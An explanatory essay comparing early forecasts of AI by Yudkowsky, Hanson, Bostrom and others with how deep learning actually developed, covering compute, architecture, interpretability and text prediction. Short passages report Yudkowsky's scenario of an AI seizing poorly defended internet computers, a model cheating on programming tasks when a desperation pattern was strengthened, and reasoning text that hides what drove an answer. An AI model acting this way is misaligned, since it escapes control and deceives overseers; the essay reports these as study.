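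These numbers are less reliable than they look. New methods and larger budgets tended to arrive together, so their effects can't be separated cleanly with statistics. The 22,000-fold saving is extrapolated from the yearly rate, and not even a 10,000-fold saving was observed directly in any model in the data. The shares also depend on how much investors were willing to spend. If companies had raised their budgets more slowly while researchers had the same ideas, the share for ideas would have been higher.

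In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind measured progress with test scores instead of prediction error. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumed that the score follows an S-shaped curve in C − D, reaching 50% when the two are equal. This put models from different years on one scale, so the team could estimate how much less compute later models need for the same capability. Their estimates of efficiency growth were higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. They may be higher because test scores also reflect methods that developers apply after pretraining, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. If the true rate is nearer sixfold than threefold, ideas have contributed slightly more than hardware.

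### Gains that appear only at large scale

Multiplying the two growth rates assumes that an idea saves the same proportion of compute at any budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by looking for the individual ideas behind the 22,000-fold gain. They varied the components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, but a model that combined the improvements achieved only a 7.9-fold reduction. Even after including other improvements from published research, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

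Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the gap between them widened as the compute budget grew. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to 2017 budgets gives a factor of about 77. The correction to the scaling laws also saves more compute at larger scale. At 2023 budgets, they could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The switch to transformers and the corrected scaling laws together made up 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

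If this is right, part of what looks like a steady flow of ideas is growth in budgets. Suppose that nobody had a new idea after the transformer and companies simply trained larger models each year. Efficiency would seem to rise every year if measured against the LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it would not rise at all if measured against the first transformer. The percentages in the table therefore depend on which model is used for comparison. If an idea cuts the compute needed by a factor of 8 on a small budget and 77 on a large one, the additional factor of nearly ten comes from the idea and the larger budget together.

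The evidence for this comes from very small models. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model of 2023, so the figures for large budgets assume that the trend continues far beyond the measurements. The total of 3,360 also falls short of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that the 22,000 figure may be about ten times too high, because models with better methods also tended to have bigger budgets.

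### Did researchers just miss the better algorithms?

Yudkowsky has since replied that the heavy use of compute is due to the researchers' limits, not a basic fact about computer science. On this view, a much cheaper method exists, and people spent billions of dollars because they failed to find it.

The human brain gives the reply some support. Growing up and learning a profession takes about thirty years, or 10⁹ seconds, in which a brain performs around 10²³ operations by Moravec's estimate and 10²⁵ by Kurzweil's. A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses ten to a thousand times more, and the resulting model still lacks some ordinary human abilities. If either estimate is roughly right, it is possible to learn with less computation. But the calculation leaves out the evolutionary search that, over hundreds of millions of years, produced the structure of a newborn's brain. An AI project would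 have to repeat some of that search or find a way around it.

Yudkowsky's desktop is better suited to running a finished model than to training one. A desktop computer in 2008 performed roughly 5 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. A language model needs about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so the machine could in principle run a billion-weight model at 25 tokens a second, though its memory would slow this down. Small modern models of about that size can hold a simple conversation but fall far short of a human mind. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would have taken the same desktop about 3,800 years.

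A weaker form of the reply is that researchers' time was scarcer than hardware. Researchers had to think of the experiments, write the code and interpret the results, and the graphics processors of 2012 would have been of little use to people who did not know what to run on them. One way to test this is to run new methods on old machines and old methods on new ones, as Johannes Fichte and colleagues did in 2020 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Programs from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019, so two decades of ideas and hardware contributed about equally. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 neural network for reading handwritten digits. He kept its size but used modern training techniques, and its error rate fell by 60%.

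For language models, the small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues come closest to such a test, and they count against Yudkowsky. If ideas alone could have replaced large computers, the past decade's ideas should have helped people with little compute a great deal. They seem to have improved efficiency at small scale less than a hundredfold, while compute grew by a factor of millions. But these experiments cover only methods that researchers have already found. Yudkowsky's case would be stronger if someone used about as much compute as AlexNet needed to train a model that matched today's leading systems, without copying a larger model's outputs. If researchers keep inventing methods for another decade and the benefits still appear mainly in the largest training runs, his position will become harder to defend.

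Yudkowsky's claim that algorithms would dominate failed as a forecast of how people would build capable AI, but his claim about what is possible on a desktop remains untested. Hanson's emphasis on old methods and cheap hardware was mostly right, apart from the transformer. Moravec was right that AI would advance as researchers gained computing power, but matching the brain's speed was not enough. The Summit supercomputer exceeded even Kurzweil's estimate of that speed in 2018, and no human-level AI followed that year. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the speed needed to run a mind, whereas the largest computing requirement in deep learning was the total number of operations needed to train one.

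### Hardware overhang

The dispute also affects what to expect once human-level AI exists. In *Hardware overhang* (2018), AI Impacts describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. People could then move that hardware to the new system, and the first powerful AI would soon have many copies.

Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg of Oxford examined a common argument for human-level AI before 2060 in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). The argument is that cheap processing power will exceed the brain's within several decades and that the software will follow within another two. The claim about software is doubtful. Sandberg (2010) pointed out in *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of their talk, that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without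 an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. AI might depend on rare insights and on experiments that people have to do one after another, in which case 10,000 researchers working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 working for ten.

If software is easy, human-level AI will arrive as soon as the largest computers can barely run it, and the speed at which people can build more hardware will at first limit any explosion. If software is hard, computers will keep improving while researchers search for the missing insight, so the breakthrough will come late, but thousands of copies or much faster versions could start running immediately. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently that AI will arrive both late and smoothly. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon made a similar argument in 2012, warning that AIs copied across the available hardware could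 quickly outnumber people.

Yudkowsky had described a more abrupt version in 2008, in which an AI takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. He noted that the brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold in five million years, while an AI that succeeded in this might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

So far, hardware seems to have been the limit in deep learning. Companies train their leading models on about as many chips as they can afford, so no one has had a vast stock of idle computers on which to run a new program. But deep learning creates its own overhang, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. Moravec foresaw this arrangement in 1998, when he expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the learning once and then pass the results to many robots.

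A training run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, needs a cluster that performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A model with 100 billion weights that writes 100 tokens (pieces of text) per second uses 2 × 10¹³ operations per second. Because of this overhang, the same cluster could in principle run about 580,000 copies of the model when training ends.

That number assumes that the company keeps the whole cluster for this purpose and that the chips run the model as efficiently as they trained it. They often run it less efficiently, because producing text one piece at a time leaves processors idle until data arrives from memory. At a tenth of the training efficiency, the cluster could run 58,000 copies. The size of the model matters about as much. To use 10²⁶ operations to train a model with only 100 billion weights, a developer would need about 170 trillion pieces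 of text. If the developer instead followed the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, about twenty pieces of text per weight, the model would have roughly 900 billion weights, and the cluster could run only about 63,000 copies at the same speed.

Running many copies is also not equivalent to employing that many workers, because some tasks require a model to write long chains of intermediate reasoning, and copies with the same weaknesses may add little to one another. Still, any company that trains a human-level system by current methods will probably be able to run tens of thousands of copies immediately, even if it had no spare hardware beforehand. Outsiders who know the training budget and the model's size could estimate the number in advance, but they could not do so for the late breakthrough that Shulman and Sandberg feared.

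## Was the design that worked simple or complicated?

The program that trains a language model can fit in a few hundred lines of code, but the trained model is a file of billions of numbers, and its makers understand only part of what those numbers do. People can therefore reasonably call AI either "clean" or "messy". "Clean" can mean short source code, few key ideas, few specialised parts, or contents that a person can read, and a system can have some of these properties without the others. A country's tax code, for example, is readable but has thousands of specialised parts.

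### What the early writers expected

Yudkowsky expected a small team to work out what intelligence is and then write a program they understood. His estimate of about ten missing insights is consistent with this. But he expected the program to have varied parts. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007) describes a mind as a system of interdependent specialised processes on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

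Hanson expected AI to develop like most technologies, through many modules and thousands of small improvements. He thought the sizes of insights follow something like a power law, with a few large ones and many small ones. In 2011 he pointed to Watson, an IBM program that had just beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by combining more than a hundred techniques for finding and weighing answers. He also saw promise in Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering the knowledge manually.

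Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984, after concluding from his earlier self-revising program, Eurisko, that AI programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. He planned for his staff to write down common knowledge until the system could read and learn for itself. A fact in Cyc links named items by a named relation, so "Bob works as an engineer" becomes works-as(Bob, engineer). Rules contain variables, such as "if X works as an engineer, X has studied mathematics" and "if X has studied mathematics, X can add". If a user asks whether Bob can add, the inference engine looks for a rule with a matching conclusion, puts Bob in place of X, and checks the rule's condition in the same way until it reaches a stored fact. It can then show each step. Cyc also keeps facts in separate contexts, so it can record that Dracula is a vampire in a novel and that vampires don't exist in the real world.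 Its makers have claimed 25 million axioms and 40,000 kinds of relation.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", wanted to combine several methods. His OpenCog project, begun in 2008, joined a probabilistic logic engine, a component that evolves small programs, and a mechanism for directing attention, all working on a shared store of knowledge. Goertzel argued that each method alone gets stuck because it has too many possibilities to search, and that the other methods can narrow its search. Yudkowsky was dismissive of hybrids of logic and neural networks, and thought people proposed them because compromise sounds wise.

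Good, the earliest of these writers, came closest to the neural networks that engineers now use. He thought his neural machine's behaviour would be "partly explicable" by a theory of the brain that he adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb had proposed that neurons that repeatedly fire together strengthen their connections until they form an assembly, which can stay active after the stimulus ends. Good added subassemblies, which several assemblies can share. He spent about twenty pages of his essay on this theory and used it to explain meaning. He wanted so many parts working at once that he suggested giving them tiny radio transmitters and receivers. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since other machines would design them.

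### Cyc and the random symbols

Hanson wrote in 2008 that if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats. Yudkowsky gave Cyc almost no chance. He proposed testing any supposed AI by replacing all the English names in it with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as before. Cyc's facts would turn into statements like G17(G402, G95), and Yudkowsky thought little would survive beyond some simple mathematics, perhaps including the number four. He thought the rest of Cyc's apparent knowledge was in the heads of the people reading the English words.

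He was right about Cyc's prospects. None of the leading language models depends on Cyc's knowledge base, and by 2011 Hanson himself acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. Cyc is still easier to audit, because a user can check every step of its reasoning, and its makers have found paying customers. But this is a much smaller success than Lenat was aiming for.

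Yudkowsky's reason for rejecting Cyc has held up less well. A language model starts with nothing except arbitrary symbols. Its training program converts each token into a number, and shuffling the numbering before training would produce an equally capable model. The symbols become useful through the enormous number of relations among them. In 2017 Alexis Conneau and colleagues represented English and Spanish words as points in space, based on the words that appeared near them in separate texts, and then rotated one set of points to fit the other. This matched roughly four in five of the English test words with a correct Spanish translation, without using any translated examples. Cyc's symbols may have failed because people had written down too few relations, and those too rigidly, rather than because symbols without a link to the world can never carry knowledge.

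### Did Yudkowsky doubt that neural networks would work?

In a 2008 blog post about the rivalry between logical and "connectionist" AI, Yudkowsky complained that people still presented neural networks as a new revolution after thirty years without real AI. Supporters of neural networks argued that because logical AI had failed, researchers should try the opposite. He called this a fallacy, because AI has many possible designs and the failure of one doesn't show that another will succeed. Elsewhere he mocked the idea that a network must become intelligent because it is parallel and interconnected like a brain, and wrote that standard networks resemble biology only superficially.

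His defenders say that these passages attack bad arguments and marketing. In the same post he called backpropagation clever and said it worked well on a wide class of problems. He also refused to treat thirty years of failure as evidence against networks. On this reading, he objected to networks mainly because he thought they were unsafe, and his other writing gives this some support. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he wrote that users of neural networks cannot tell how the networks reach their decisions. He especially feared a stock of powerful, publicly available techniques that could produce a dangerous AI but not a safe one. That fear implies he thought opaque methods might work.

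Critics answer that nobody who expected the deep learning revolution would have written about networks this way. In the comments under the blog post, he called himself "no fan of neurons". The network he praised there had about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation, and controlled a robot that learned to run in about a minute. Its builders knew exactly how it worked, so it is an example of the kind of AI he hoped for, and his praise for it is little evidence of what he expected from large trained networks.

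Some critics go further and say Yudkowsky favoured symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit facts and rules, as late as 2015 or 2016. The evidence is weak. It came from one person's memory of a Facebook discussion, and in January 2026 that person looked up the old comments and said the recollection had been unreliable. Yudkowsky had also written in 2008 that traditional symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon.

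Yudkowsky's later statements strongly suggest that he had underestimated neural networks as well as thinking them unsafe. In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he was still not convinced that developers could reach human-level performance simply by enlarging a GPT model to 3 × 10¹⁴ weights and training it on 10¹³ examples. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he had been wrong to doubt that deep learning would lead all the way to general intelligence. Most researchers also underestimated networks in 2008, when a leading laboratory had little more to show than networks that could read handwritten digits, but Legg was already more optimistic.

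### The code and the parts

In 2023 Karpathy published nanoGPT, a program that defines a language model in about 300 lines and trains it in about 300 more. It can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. His nanochat (2025) has about 8,000 lines and adds the rest of what a simple chatbot needs, including training on conversations and a web page for using it. The code specific to AI is short, but both programs rely on far longer software libraries to run.

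The network itself is highly repetitive. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, is a stack of 96 blocks with the same design. Each block has an attention step, in which every token draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. If the model represents a token by d numbers, the attention step uses four tables of d × d weights and the feed-forward step uses two tables of d × 4d. That makes 12d² weights per block. GPT-3 has d = 12,288, so the whole stack has

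96 × 12 × 12,288² ≈ 174 billion weights

OpenAI gives the total as 175 billion weights, so two numbers and a short formula account for almost the entire count. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 350 gigabytes, roughly ten million times as much space as nanoGPT's code.

Newer models are less uniform. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024, the feed-forward step contains 256 smaller networks called experts, and a routing step chooses eight of them for each token. This looks like the modular design that Hanson and Goertzel expected, but the experts share one design and start with random weights. Nobody assigns them subjects such as law or chemistry, so any specialisation comes from training. The design therefore specifies far fewer distinct parts than the trained model contains.

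Game-playing systems also became simpler. DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016) used separate networks to suggest moves and judge positions, along with hand-designed inputs, fast simulated games and a tree search that looked ahead. A year later, AlphaGo Zero played better with only one network and the tree search. It still needed the search, so not every successful system was just one big network.

A lot of complicated work happens outside the network. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Google's 2023 report on PaLM 2 credited more people for work on the data than for work on the architecture. A modern agent also uses search engines, programming tools and sometimes proof checkers, which follow explicit rules of the kind symbolic AI researchers studied. Hanson would recognise all this as the accumulation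 of many people's small contributions.

### How many insights did it take?

An insight can be very short and still take a long time to find. The Perceptron, an early neural network from 1957, multiplied two inputs by weights, added a constant, and answered "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b was above zero. It could not learn the rule "exactly one of these inputs is 1". Answering "yes" when only one input is 1 requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Answering "no" when both inputs are 0 and when both are 1 requires b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, which contradicts the first result.

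Extra layers do not help if they only multiply and add, since a single layer could do the same work as two. Putting a simple nonlinear function between the layers removes this limit, and backpropagation provides a way to find the weights. Yudkowsky dated backpropagation to 1974, seventeen years after the Perceptron, and wrote that, without knowing the history, he would have guessed that it took a few hours to invent, and three days at most. The delay is a problem for anyone who infers a fast arrival from a small number of missing insights.

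One could easily list about ten insights since 2011, such as better optimisers, shortcuts that carry signals past a layer, attention and the transformer, pretraining on text, scaling laws, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fridman in 2023 that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor through many small changes, which agrees with Hanson. OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to check how much each change contributed.

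Gundlach and colleagues found that, apart from the transformer and the corrected scaling laws, all the efficiency improvements they could account for multiply to a factor of only about 2.6. The result favours Yudkowsky, although it covers only pretraining and depends on extrapolating from small models. It also fits Hanson's power law, in which a few large insights can outweigh many small ones.

Neither man described this kind of insight well. Yudkowsky expected insights into how intelligence works, but the ones that mattered most were about how to train a network without understanding what it would learn. In a 2023 talk, he guessed that AI would surpass humanity after zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer. If he is right, the total number of breakthroughs will be close to his 2011 estimate, but researchers will have built such an AI without the understanding he thought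 they needed.

### How much of a trained network can people read?

A neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, and a concept is usually spread over many neurons. This loosely resembles Good's idea of subassemblies shared by several assemblies, though language models learn by backpropagation, not Hebb's rule. To interpret the network, researchers first have to separate the overlapping concepts.

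In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to imitate the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using units that are mostly inactive. People can often label such a unit by looking at the text that activates it. The team then traced which units influenced one another for a given prompt, and checked the result by altering the corresponding activity in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated units for Texas, then units for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento.

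The same method showed that the model's account of its own work can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the answer and another to work out the last digit. But when it was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it showed only part of the computation.

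Developers can also try to make a network readable from the start. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which almost all weights were zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). For simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a program, they could isolate a small set of connections that performed the task. But such models need roughly a hundred to a thousand times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability, so no company is likely to build its main product this way.

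More recent work has found readable patterns in much larger models. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2026) identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks. This causal finding could help developers notice trouble, but knowing what one pattern does is far from reading the whole model.

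Reasoning models seem easier to read because they write out intermediate steps in English, but those steps can omit what led to the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. David Bau, a computer scientist who studies the inner workings of neural networks, told the online magazine Persuasion that developers try to train models to keep this text readable. He said a model could still use English-looking words to encode other information, or carry out a process that the words do not reflect at all.

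### The scores

| Writer | Short source code | Few key ideas | Few specialised parts | Readable contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No clear claim | Expected few: mixed | Expected several: mixed | Hoped for it, warned that networks lack it: mixed |
| Hanson | Expected long code: mixed | Expected a few large and many small: mixed | Expected many: failed | Expected much hand-coded knowledge: failed |
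| Lenat | Expected long code: mixed | No clear claim | Expected many: failed | Expected it: failed |
| Goertzel | Expected long code: mixed | No clear claim | Expected several: failed | Expected it in part: failed |
| Good | No clear claim | No clear claim | Expected one large network: held up | Expected it in part: mixed |

The scores for specialised parts cover only the model, not the tools around it. If the tools count, Hanson and Goertzel do better. The scores for source code are mixed because the core program is short but the complete product is not. Good's score on readability is mixed because people can partly explain trained networks, as he expected, but with methods that draw little on his theory.

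Yudkowsky and Hanson's supporters could both claim victory because they were judging different properties. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and more general abilities than even he had argued for in his debate with Hanson. He is right that GPT-3 is closer to his own position than to Hanson's collection of modules. But he recalled making the argument with the example that people design cars without a special brain region for car design, and a reader who searched the published debate could not find that passage. He did clearly say there that a few deep insights separated existing AI from human-level AI. Hanson's supporters reply to that claim by pointing to the thousands of engineers, the data pipelines and the steady improvements from one model to the next.

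In 2008 the number of insights needed to build AI mattered mainly because, if a few were enough, a small team with one brilliant idea might leap ahead of everyone else. A simple architecture does not imply that a small team could get ahead this way. The transformer's design fits on a page, and its inventors at Google published it in 2017 for anyone to copy.

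## Why was general ability from predicting text a surprise?

The Google researchers who designed the transformer wanted better machine translation. By 2020 OpenAI had used the design to build a model that could translate, answer trivia questions and do simple arithmetic, although it had been trained only to predict the next piece of text. Most early writers on the intelligence explosion had expected that a machine would first learn to reason or to rewrite its own code, and that fluent language would come late.

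### Why language was expected late

Researchers call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would require human-level AI. Fanya Montalvo proposed the term in the 1980s, and by 1991 the standard examples were vision and natural language. Language seemed to qualify because sentences leave so much unsaid. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader needs to know how objects fit inside one another to tell that "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Early programs avoided this difficulty by dealing only with a tiny, simple world. In the 1970s, as Bostrom recounts in *Superintelligence*, SHRDLU answered typed English questions about simulated blocks, but the methods behind such demonstrations often proved hard to extend.

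Bostrom expected AI to master language at about the same time as nearly everything else. He wrote that anyone who built an AI that could "understand natural language as well as a human adult" would probably either have human-level AI already or be "but a very short step from such a general capability". In his main takeover scenario, a seed AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are, and only then acquires other skills such as persuasion. Yudkowsky planned to give a seed AI a built-in sense for program code, comparable to human vision, so that it could start working on itself early.

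The blogger Terence Eden, in *Book Review*, counts Bostrom's remark about language among the book's weaker predictions. Computers can now interpret most ordinary language, he writes, but general intelligence hasn't followed. He allows that people can argue about the word "understand", and whether Bostrom was wrong depends on its definition. If understanding means following a conversation and answering questions about a document, language models managed it by about 2023, and three years later they still depended on people for much other work. If it means grasping everything an adult would, nobody has met Bostrom's condition and his claim is untested. Either way, someone who believed him in 2014 would have been surprised that a machine could use language so fluently while remaining so limited in other work.

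### Prediction as a test of intelligence

A few people had connected predicting text with intelligence much earlier. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon described asking a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and telling them the correct letter after each wrong guess. The person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly and made most mistakes at the start of words and syllables, where the sentence could continue in more ways. In another test, a person who could see the previous 100 letters guessed the next one on the first try 80 times out of 100. Shannon estimated from these results that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter, compared with 4.76 if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely.

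Shannon saw that a good predictor can also shorten a message. If the guesser had an identical twin who always made the same guesses, the twin could rebuild the whole passage from the 40 characters the guesser missed and a mark for each correct guess.

Computers do the same with probabilities. Suppose a sentence begins "Roses are" and the next word must be one of four. A program that treats the four words alike needs two bits for each. A program that uses some information about roses can give the likelier words shorter codes:

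| Next word | Probability | Code | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/2 | 0 | 1 bit |
| white | 1/4 | 10 | 2 bits |
| yellow | 1/8 | 110 | 3 bits |
| pink | 1/8 | 111 | 3 bits |

A word with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. If the words turn up as often as their probabilities imply, the average length is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, which saves an eighth of the space. If most of the roses in the text are pink, the same code makes the file longer. A program therefore compresses well only if its probabilities match the text.

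*Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) proposed text compression as a measure of machine intelligence. Mahoney noted that answering "What are roses?" takes the same knowledge as completing "Roses are". He also argued that perfect compression is harder than passing the Turing test, because a machine could pass by always giving the most likely reply, while a perfect compressor needs the right probability for every reply. The best of the seven programs he tested needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland*, well above the human range. When he scrambled a novel by swapping letters, words or phrases, he found that the better compressors had made more use of grammar and meaning.

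The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctorate, put money behind the idea in 2006. KurzweilAI's *Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge* (2006) announced 50,000 euros for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia to less than the record of 18 megabytes. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* describes the aim as encouraging intelligent programs "as a path to AGI". Between 2006 and 2017 the record fell from 1.466 to 1.225 bits per character. In July 2007 Baldrson, a reader of the technology site Slashdot, claimed in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* that an entry at 1.319 had almost reached the threshold for artificial intelligence, meaning Shannon's upper figure of 1.3. An entry fell below 1.3 in 2009, but nobody thought it was intelligent. Shannon's figure was for plain prose without punctuation or capitals, whereas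 the Wikipedia file contains a lot of repetitive formatting.

These people had found the training goal that later worked, but expected it to work on a much smaller scale. In *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, Mahoney estimated that AI would need between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ characters of training text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 10¹². In his 2009 *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney argued against using more than a gigabyte, partly because a person handles about that much language in a lifetime and partly because a program with more text could simply count how often each sentence occurs. He still called it an "open question" whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone.

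The prize's rules also kept out large networks. An entry's size includes the decompression program and any trained weights, and GPT-3's weights are 350 times the size of the current contest's one-gigabyte file. A contestant can avoid this by training the network during decompression, but the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* explains that large transformers are too slow for the time limit. Limited computing power was a far greater obstacle in the 1990s. One early neural network needed days on a workstation to learn from 10 to 20 kilobytes of text, according to Mahoney's paper *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks*.

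### What it takes to guess the next word

A language model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which often has 50,000 or more. The training program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next in the text, and adjusts the weights to reduce −log p. The average of −log p over the text is the error L in the scaling laws. Apart from a change of units, it is also the number of bits per token that the model would need to compress the text.

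Reducing the error further takes different kinds of knowledge. As an example, the Hutter Prize organisers removed twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about web documents. Matching patterns is enough to fill a few gaps, because the same words appear nearby. Grammar determines the form of a verb. Another gap comes before the word "types" and a list of two items, so filling it requires counting the list. Filling in the name of a third document format, missing from the opening words, requires knowledge of the subject. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has given a harder example, a detective novel that ends just before the detective names the culprit. To predict the name reliably, a model would have to use the clues.

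Training doesn't force a model to acquire such abilities, because shortcuts also reduce the error. It may also be hard to tell from the error when a model has acquired one. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a step of reasoning. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/32 has an error of five bits on that token, and a model that is nearly certain of it has an error close to zero. Learning to reason would then lower the average error by only 0.005 bits per token, out of a total of two or three. This is partly why even people who could forecast the error accurately did not know which skills a model would acquire.

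### GPT-2 and GPT-3

An early hint came in 2017, when Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units turned out to track whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews.

In 2019 Radford's team released GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights, trained on about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The team then tested it on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after an article and let the model continue. On a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four older systems that had learned from over 127,000 example questions. It did badly on other tasks. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences chosen at random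 from the article, and it answered only 4% of a set of factual questions correctly.

In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI built GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. They tested it on each task with three kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, the one-shot prompt added one worked example, and the few-shot prompt added as many as fitted, usually 10 to 100. A few-shot prompt for translation might list several English words with their French equivalents and end with a new English word. The weights stayed fixed, so the model could pick up the task only from the prompt. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64% with no examples, 68% with one and 71% with many, which matched or beat the best systems trained for that test.

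When given examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time. A smaller version with 13 billion weights got two-digit sums right only about half the time. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. But accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and 9% with five, so the model had not learned the general method. It also did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, which most people would find easier than long addition.

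### Training on answers that a program can check

Starting in 2024, companies added a second kind of training, reinforcement learning, on a large scale. The model tries a task, and the training program makes the actions that led to success more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check a final answer or run a test.

The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its version in January 2025. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward r, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

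A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek applied this to a pretrained model without showing it any worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it began to write longer answers in which it rechecked its own steps. By July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

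Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is new. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that, with hundreds of attempts per problem, the original pretrained models solved at least as many problems as versions further trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the extra training mostly helped the models find solutions in fewer attempts, when they could already find them occasionally. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it then solved some problems that the original failed in every attempt. Both studies used fairly small models, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

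### How much did human knowledge matter?

In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how much a machine would need from human civilisation. Yudkowsky argued that a better mental architecture let humans overtake animals that had a head start of millions of years. He expected a sufficiently good AI to rediscover most human knowledge quickly or do without it. Hanson imagined giving a group of people better brains and leaving them alone in a forest. He thought ordinary people would still outcompete them because of everything society has accumulated.

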